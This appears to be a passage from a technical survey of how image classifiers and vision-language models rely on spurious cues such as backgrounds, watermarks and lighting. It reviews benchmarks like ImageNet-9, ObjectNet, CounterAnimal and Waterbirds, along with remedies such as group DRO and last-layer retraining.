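Networks trained on any of the background-only versions correctly classified about 40% to 50% of the original photographs, compared with 11% by chance. Scenery explains much of this accuracy but probably not all of it, because the blanked-out box where the object was shows the object's size, which is also a clue. A network trained only on objects against black, which could not have learned anything about scenery, still reached about 23% on the background-only tests.

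A background can mislead a classifier even when the object is visible. Xiao and colleagues tested the worst case by looking for backgrounds that would make the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one such background for 87.5% of the objects. The backgrounds were cut from real ImageNet pictures, with no pixels altered to deceive the network. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and at least one insect background did so for 66.55% of them.

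The 87.5% figure assumes an opponent who can search through many backgrounds for each object, so it is not an error rate. Most insect backgrounds misled the network far less often than the worst ones. With randomly chosen backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L was still right about three times in four. When the background always came from one particular wrong class, as in Mixed-Next, it was right 71.2% of the time.

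For a third measure, Xiao and colleagues compared the network's answers on three versions of each test picture: the original, the object on a random background, and the background alone. They counted the background as necessary if the network classified the original correctly but got the object wrong on the random background. This was true of about 35% of pictures for a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs. The original background led the network to a wrong answer that it avoided when the background changed in only about 3% of pictures.

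The 35% probably overestimates how many pictures need their background, because it compares original photographs with pasted ones. The same network scored 85.95% on the originals, 73.80% on Mixed-Same and 53.58% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the total drop occurred even when the new background was of the right class. A random background also usually comes from another class, so it points to a wrong answer instead of being neutral.

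### Training on random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background does not correlate with the object's class. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%, close to chance. They report that it scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on normal photographs when both were tested on random backgrounds, though the figures in their full results table imply a gain of 18.0 points. On Mixed-Next, the gain was 22.3 points.

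But accuracy on normal photographs fell from 85.95% to 73.23%. A third network's results in the same table suggest that ignoring useful context did not cause this drop.

| Training images | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% |

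The network trained on Mixed-Same could learn from backgrounds as usual and had a background gap of 23 points, but it still lost 10.9 points of accuracy on normal photographs. Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on crude cut-outs without any intact photographs. Cleaner pasting, or a mixture of pasted and normal pictures, might keep most of the benefit and lose much less accuracy, but the table includes neither.

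The remedy also requires the experimenter to know in advance that the background is the irrelevant cue. A standard defence against tiny malicious pixel changes, which does not use that knowledge, did not reduce the gap.

### Do more accurate models rely on backgrounds less?

Xiao and colleagues seem to describe the relationship between accuracy and reliance on backgrounds in two ways. In their abstract, they report that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. In their introduction, they report that these models exploit background correlations more and are also more robust to changes of background.

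The two statements describe different tests. One shows the network a background with no object and measures how much it can infer. The other keeps the object in view and measures how much accuracy changes with the background. Among the networks trained on IN-9L, the least accurate design scored 41.5% on the background alone and the most accurate scored 45.7%, while the background gap fell from 22.0 points to 13.0. The more accurate networks were slightly better at classifying images from the background alone, but they had improved much more at recognising objects.

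More accurate models are better able to use backgrounds, yet they depend on them less when the object is visible. The log-odds from the cow and camel example show how both can happen. If the evidence from the background grows a little and the evidence from the object grows a lot, the network follows the object more often when the two disagree, even though it would also do better than before on an empty field. With five designs in each group, this pattern is only a tendency. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-50 had the smallest gap, and two designs more accurate than it had gaps of 7.8 and 8.7 points.

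### ObjectNet: household objects at unusual angles

Photographers usually show a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room. A classifier trained on such pictures can learn to depend on the angle as well as the room, and pasting a cut-out chair onto a beach does not test for dependence on the angle. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead collected new photographs by paying 5,982 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes.

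A phone app assigned each worker an object and one of four rooms to take it to (a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom). An animated box on the screen then showed which of 50 rotations to use and whether to photograph the object from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The app picked the room, rotation and camera angle at random so that none of them would reveal the object's class. Workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees. They never saw an example picture, because it might have influenced which chair or teapot they chose.

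The workers sent in 95,824 images, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen, sent by workers who did not own the object. The final set covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. It is only a test set, and its licence forbids training on it.

Six ImageNet-trained classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. Newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap between the two scores did not close. In a trial, seven human annotators named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

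Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For each class, they ranked the settings of each factor from best to worst by ResNet-152's performance, then averaged over classes. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints.

Choosing the best and worst settings after seeing the results exaggerates the differences between them. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a network recognises an object 29% of the time (ResNet-152's average on the shared classes), chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 15 percentage points above the worst. The figure for rooms is therefore weak evidence that backgrounds caused the drop. Workers could also choose the spot within the room, so the background might be a bare floor or a crowded shelf.

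Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their licence's ban on training with ObjectNet images, to test whether the drop came from a superficial peculiarity of the pictures that a network could quickly learn. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet images and tested it on others. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight training images per class, and to 50% with 64. In a survey of 11 other datasets, eight images per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. Varied angles and rooms are evidently harder to learn from a few examples. However, the experiment retrained only the last layer, so it was limited to ResNet-152's existing features. A network retrained throughout might have learned more.

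### Borji's objection

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, suggested a simpler explanation, that classifiers may be naming other objects in the picture. An ImageNet picture usually shows a single object close up, while an ObjectNet picture shows part of a home. If a picture labeled "banana" shows a banana beside a toaster, a classifier that answers "toaster" is marked wrong even though the toaster is there. Barbu and colleagues had also reported how often the right label was among the classifier's top five answers, which helps with such cases, but a picture of a crowded kitchen can easily show more than five objects.

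Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet images from the classes it shares with ImageNet, then ran six classifiers on the crops. Cropping recovered about 10 to 15 points of accuracy compared with the published results. In a fairer comparison, where his own code processed the crops and the full images in the same way, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

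Borji still agreed with the main finding, that classifiers score lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. He calculated that adding 30 points to the published ObjectNet scores would still leave them at least 15 points below the ImageNet scores. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), the longer version of the work, reached the same conclusion.

The crops show how much of the loss depends on the object's surroundings, but they do not isolate a background shortcut. Cropping removes competing objects along with the scenery, and it enlarges the target object, as it did with the camera-trap animals. The loss that remains after cropping must have other causes, and rotation and viewpoint are obvious candidates. Borji also found wrong labels, objects in dim light or half hidden by a hand, and objects that he thought people could hardly recognise. A few objects, such as a container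 of pet food, could be recognised only by reading the packet.

ObjectNet therefore shows convincingly that a high ImageNet score does not carry over to photos taken in ordinary homes. ImageNet-9 gives better evidence of how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the background, because it changes the background while keeping the objects the same.

### CLIP and the CounterAnimal photographs

CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. To classify a picture without further training, CLIP compares it with one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a vulture", and picks the closest match. Early CLIP models lost much less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers on many altered versions of ImageNet, which suggested that broad training data had largely solved the problem.

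Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. They built a test around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each of these 45 animals, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate formed the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed the hard group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

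The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to select photographs recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. These results overstate the problem because the pictures were chosen based on this model's failures, so the results of other CLIP models are a better guide. In the table, B, L and bigG are increasing sizes of vision transformer, and the last column is the error on hard photographs divided by the error on easy ones.

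| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.9 |
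| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.9 |

Larger models lost fewer points, as did models trained on more carefully filtered data, such as DataComp-1B. More data of the same kind made little difference, as the two ViT-B/16 rows show. Wang and colleagues take the smaller drops as a sign that size and data quality help. But all 21 models they list made between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many errors on the photographs with hard backgrounds as on the easy ones. The best models made fewer errors on both sets, but their ratios were no better than those of the other models.

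In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that background bias persists in large vision-language models and conclude that scale alone does not remove it. The steady error ratio is consistent with that conclusion.

Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP on CounterAnimal. This shows that each kind of model has its own shortcuts, which a test designed for the other can miss. It does not show that ImageNet classifiers depend less on backgrounds in general, because a test built from CLIP's failures is bound to be harder for CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on a mixture of newly found and known spurious cues, with CLIP more robust than linear classifiers.

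Researchers dispute how much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from the background. The easy and hard groups contain different photographs of different animals, so a vulture in a tree may also be smaller, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by cropping each picture to the animal and replacing the remaining background with grey. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10% and 6%, nearly the same as before, so something in the animals' appearance must have caused the difficulty. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) adds that whether an answer is right or wrong doesn't show which cue the model used. A model may recognise a water ouzel by the water, or mistake a jaguar for a cheetah even when it relies on the animal itself.

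*SwordBench* (2026) still presents the drop on CounterAnimal as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. That may well be right for smaller CLIP models, but the grey-background result is a good reason to doubt it for the strongest ones. Angles may be a more persistent weakness than backgrounds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP with other classifiers on ImageNet pictures labelled by what makes them unusual. CLIP was more robust on six of ten factors and about the same on backgrounds, but it did worse on unusual poses and partial views.

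### Multimodal models that answer questions

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in 15 models that take a picture and a question and reply in text, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They started from 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, rather than guessing which cues might mislead the models. They then narrowed these down to 194 where human reviewers agreed that a spurious correlation was to blame. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the question is about the weather.

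For each question, they used an image generator to make ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions where at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue. Background context is only one of six categories of cue in the set. The two largest are objects that often appear together and objects that dominate the picture.

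| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 15.32% | 47.02% | 82.74% |
| o3 | 29.03% | 50.00% | 85.48% |
| o4-mini | 33.06% | 51.45% | 82.02% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42% | 37.42% | 78.79% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10% | 42.90% | 78.79% |
| Random guessing | 40.70% | 40.70% | 40.70% |

No model beat random guessing on the original pictures, and the best score was 37.9%. GPT-4o was almost certain to score poorly because the questions came from its own mistakes. Other models may share its weaknesses, but some of the pictures may also simply be hard. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and models scored 30 to 50 points lower on them than on ordinary questions. Even that comparison favors the hypothesis, because the two sets use different questions and, with only ten pictures on each side, some of the 124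 cues probably passed the 30-point filter by luck. All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 42.90% to 58.06%. Asking it only to reason step by step gave 48.39%.

Training helped far more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, on generated pictures for some of the cues, then tested it on original pictures with other cues. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model had learned to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had depended on those shortcuts.

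A model could also score well by learning to reject whichever answer the scene most suggests, because that answer is wrong in every picture of that training set. This rule would be another shortcut, since it would work on new misleading pictures but fail on ordinary ones, where the suggested answer is usually right. Mixing misleading and ordinary questions in the training set makes the rule less useful. Trained on such a mix, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 64.8% on the misleading pictures and 74.5% on the ordinary questions.

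## Bird and car pictures with planted cues

Researchers can seldom tell how strongly a background correlates with a class in natural photographs, or which training pictures break the pattern. Some therefore plant the false cue themselves, so that they can choose how often it matches the correct label, know every exception, and train the same network at several correlation strengths.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

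The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.

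| Group | Training images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |

In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups, and average accuracy, which weights the groups by their training shares and so works like an in-distribution test. Errors on the smallest group, waterbirds on land, barely change the average. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would average 98.8%.

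A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy, but 60.0% in its worst group. A rule that used only the background would average 95% and score zero on both mismatched groups, so the network used the bird to some extent. It also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had evidently memorised many of these exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done.

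### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which those 56 images count for about 1%. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the group averages instead:

minimise over w: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)),

where g is one of the four groups, n_g is its number of images and the sum runs over those images. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight and repeats four steps:

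1. Draw an image from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network along the gradient of the image's loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.01, all four groups start with equal weights, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the others. After 100 draws from each group, the weight of the waterbirds on land rises from 25% to about 69%.

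This fails if the network can memorise its training set, because every group's loss then approaches zero and even the largest leaves little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping after one pass over the data.

| Training procedure | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
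| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The same restraint made ordinary training much worse. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and training did little to correct its errors on them because those errors added so little to the average loss.

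Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by trial, gives small groups more weight in training. In a wider search of settings that included this adjustment, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Sampling each group equally often, without group DRO, reached 88.0%, so balanced sampling alone was enough for most of the improvement.

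Either remedy needs a label for the background of every training image, so someone must already suspect the background. The labels can be imperfect, though. In a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the irrelevant cue was gender. When the team replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four unrelated attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

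### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network differently, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of the network can stay as it is. A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, so a network can fail on mismatched pictures either because it lacks features for the bird or because it gives them too little weight. To find out which, the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against scenery and against plain grey.

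| Training images | Worst group, scenery | Worst group, grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched pictures recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave more weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's raw class scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the log-odds in the cow and camel example.

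The network trained only on grey had no scenery to learn from, yet it did about as badly on real scenery as the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy without any shortcut, so a low worst-group score does not prove that there is one.

To reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds, Kirichenko and colleagues train it normally, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Only this small set needs background labels. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

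Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers contain the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, the pairing that Shah and colleagues had used. A new last layer could recover the photograph's class with high accuracy when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, but not when the digit always matched.

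The ImageNet-9 experiments left open whether training on a mix of pasted and intact pictures would avoid the loss of accuracy on normal photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same method on such a mix, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on equal numbers of each. Accuracy on random backgrounds improved significantly, while accuracy on the original photographs dropped only slightly.

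Earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the new set is as unbalanced as the old one. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same, but a large improvement when the new set was better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the larger share of mismatched pictures.

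The choice of pictures within each group matters too. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects a smaller training set from Waterbirds that covers a wide range of visual concepts, and 18.8% of the selected images have a mismatched background. Random selection scored 52.3% in the worst group. Matching the group sizes of the concept-based set raised this to 63.7%, still below the concept-based method. Choosing difficult images with those same group sizes scored only 52.2%.

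### Remedies without group labels or mismatched pictures

Both remedies depend on pictures whose subject and background don't match. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed all 240 such pictures from the training set, leaving only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

| Method | Worst group, with mismatched pictures | Worst group, without them |
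| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Without counterexamples, both remedies did worse than ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer make their own counterexamples. They label the bird's position in 287 pictures, train a small network to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest, fill the gaps the birds leave, and paste the birds onto backgrounds drawn at random from either class. This reached about 92% accuracy in the worst group without any mismatched photographs. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the Waterbirds test pictures are also pasted birds, like the extra pictures the method trains on.

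*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy in the worst group under the same perfect correlation. Its method adds a stage of pretraining that makes models such as CLIP less sensitive to backgrounds, and it needs no labelled minority groups. The method also beat a control model trained with labels on the same data when classifying people's gender in natural photographs.

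Lighter methods have helped less. One approach trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that network does poorly on. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that this approach raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 79.1% at the usual correlation and from 46.4% to 61.5% at a perfect one. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) routed a vision network's features through a frozen part of a language model. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose only from 12.5% to 20.2%.

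Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Using ordinary training and a pretrained ResNet-50 on the standard Waterbirds set, Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% accuracy in the worst group, while Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9%. A remedy's score is therefore most informative when compared with the score for ordinary training in the same paper.

### Two cues in UrbanCars

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but natural data often contain several irrelevant cues. In the CheXpert chest X-rays, for instance, these can include both the patient's race and gender. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) suggests that simple balancing may therefore work differently across datasets.

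*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two cues together, the background and a second object. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background such as an alley or a forest road, and an object on the right such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each cue matches the car in 95% of training images, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the background doesn't match in 4.75%, only the object doesn't match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has no such correlations.

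With ordinary training, in-distribution accuracy was 97.6%. It fell by 15.3 points when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were.

Adding log-odds shows why two misleading cues together reduce accuracy far more than the drops from each cue alone suggest. A cue that is right 95% of the time contributes log-odds of 2.94. Suppose the car itself contributes 4 towards the right answer. If only the background misleads, the other cue cancels it and the total is still 4. If both mislead, the total is 4 − 5.89 = −1.89, and the answer is wrong. A test that changes one cue at a time can therefore miss a heavy reliance on both.

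Li and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts using labels for one or both cues. In the table, "balanced subset" means ordinary training on a smaller set with groups of equal size. A negative drop means a gain.

| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, background mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
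| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Balanced subset, background labels | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced subset, object labels | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

Suppressing one cue made the network more vulnerable to the other. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up the next. When the network can no longer use the background to lower its loss, it can still use the object, which matches the correct label 95% of the time.

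Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation. In the ordinary network, a matching background offsets a misleading object. Without the background's influence, a misleading object causes a larger drop, even if the network gives the object no more weight than before. The results for the balanced subset with background labels fit this explanation. The drop was about the same whether the object alone or both cues misled, and the drop for both was roughly half that of ordinary training. With object labels, the loss of this offset is unlikely to explain everything, because a misleading background alone did nearly as much damage as both cues did to the ordinary network. However, that subset holds only about a tenth of the data, so the network may also have learned less about cars.

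Methods without cue labels are sensitive to how long the network has trained. After one pass over the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice, one such method, uses a briefly trained network to choose which images to weight more heavily. When that brief training lasted one pass, the background drop shrank to 8.1 points and the object drop grew to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop grew to 23.3 points and the object drop shrank to 5.3.

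Li and colleagues' remedy trains several last layers on one set of features. Each layer learns from pictures with a different cue altered, and another layer estimates which of these layers to rely on for a given image. This method reduced the drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Developers must know both cues in advance, but they don't need labels for individual images.

### The watermark on the cartons

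Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training pictures of the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 recognised 48% of those validation pictures, compared with 76% across all classes.

To test whether models were using the watermark as a cue, the team overlaid a transparent watermark on every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. The new watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", so a model that responds to it is reacting to such writing rather than to a factory's name. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models tested, carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by an average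 of 10.7 points.

The rise for cartons is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the overall fall in accuracy, since writing across a box should not make it easier to recognise. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability for "carton" over all pictures rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark covers part of the object, which could account for some of the remaining loss.

CLIP models gained 12 to 16 percentage points on cartons, or six to eight pictures, since ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models.

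The small number of carton pictures also weakens some of the evidence that removing one shortcut in ImageNet strengthens another. Retraining the last layer with altered backgrounds increased the carton gain from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. A comparison of pretrained models showed a larger effect. One model was pretrained on 3.6 billion images, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet. It lost far less accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of objects than an ordinary ImageNet model of the same design, but its background gap was nearly twice as large (10.4 points against 5.4).

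### Are pasted pictures a fair model?

A bird cut out and pasted into a bamboo forest may not match the lighting of its background, as it would in an ordinary photograph. The backgrounds also fall into two distinct types, and the researchers know the cue before they start. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels. The carton watermark is good evidence that ordinary collections also contain false cues that are easy to learn and highly reliable, but a remedy developed on pasted birds may still not work elsewhere.

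*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for the same methods on several datasets. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of natural photographs of objects in different contexts. Across methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

To find out why, Bell and colleagues estimated how much of each dataset's difficulty comes from the false cue. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with more weight on small groups, then compared how much probability each gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

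K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network) ].

A high K means that reducing reliance on the cue helps a lot. Waterbirds and a version of it with urban and rural backgrounds both scored 1.32. The CheXpert X-rays, which are not composite images, scored almost the same at 1.35. NICO++ scored −0.47, which suggests that its worst groups are hard for other reasons and that correcting for a false cue would help little.

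Pasted birds therefore seem a reasonable model for natural data with one strong, known cue, but a poor one for photographs that are difficult for other reasons. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the remedy that works best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the new data. But calculating K requires group labels, so this advice does not help with a cue that nobody has noticed, such as the carton watermark before it was discovered.

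## Lighting, colour and traces of the camera

In a well-known machine learning story, a neural network relies on a cue that nobody had noticed, like the watermark on the cartons. In the usual version, the US Army trains the network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classifies photographs held back from training perfectly, but does no better than chance on a new batch. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones.

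Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions contradict each other. In the one that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed in 1992, the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day, and the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without. In others, the cue is the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. No version can be traced to a report or a named team. Jeff Kaufman, who also looked for the source in *Detecting Tanks*, ruled out one widely used set of images as the origin because the story was already in print in 1992.

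In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described attending a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier, where he suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

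There is no record that anyone tested Fredkin's suggestion. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal's work and that people later retold the suggestion as fact, but this link is conjecture. Kanal's group used a filter that removes absolute brightness, which makes a brightness shortcut less likely in their system.

A similar mistake did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose account Branwen quotes. Dietterich's students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. The alcohol formed a different pattern of bubbles each day. The classifier seemed surprisingly good until a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Photographing one class per session makes the class correlate with everything else that changes between sessions, including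 the light.

### Why cropping does not remove the light

A background cue lies outside the object, so cropping or masking can remove most of it. Light is different because it affects the object's own pixels. Roughly, a camera records

I_c(x) = L_c(x) · R_c(x),

where c is a colour channel (red, green or blue), x is a position in the image, L is the light that falls there and R is the share of it that the surface reflects.

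Suppose a grey shirt reflects 60% of each colour and is lit by a lamp with 20% more red and 20% less blue than white light. Its red, green and blue values are 0.72, 0.60 and 0.48. Red is 1.5 times as strong as blue in every pixel of the shirt, even after someone cuts the shirt out and discards the background.

If the light is even across the scene, dividing each channel by its average over the image cancels L. But the result depends on the average colour of the scene, so the background affects the object's corrected colour. In a picture full of grass, for example, the division weakens green everywhere, including on the shirt. The correction also fails for shadows, where L changes from place to place.

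### Colour casts tied to the class

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested a colour cast alongside two cues that are easier to remove from the image. They pasted small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, onto CIFAR-10 photographs. In one version, they tinted the whole image with a colour that matched the class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The other versions used a coloured square in the corner or the type of background as the cue.

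With ten equally common classes, colour is a strong clue even at p = 0.5. If the mismatched colours are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each colour makes its own class 9p / (1 − p) times as likely as any other single class. That is 9 times at p = 0.5, 36 times at 0.8 and 171 times at 0.95.

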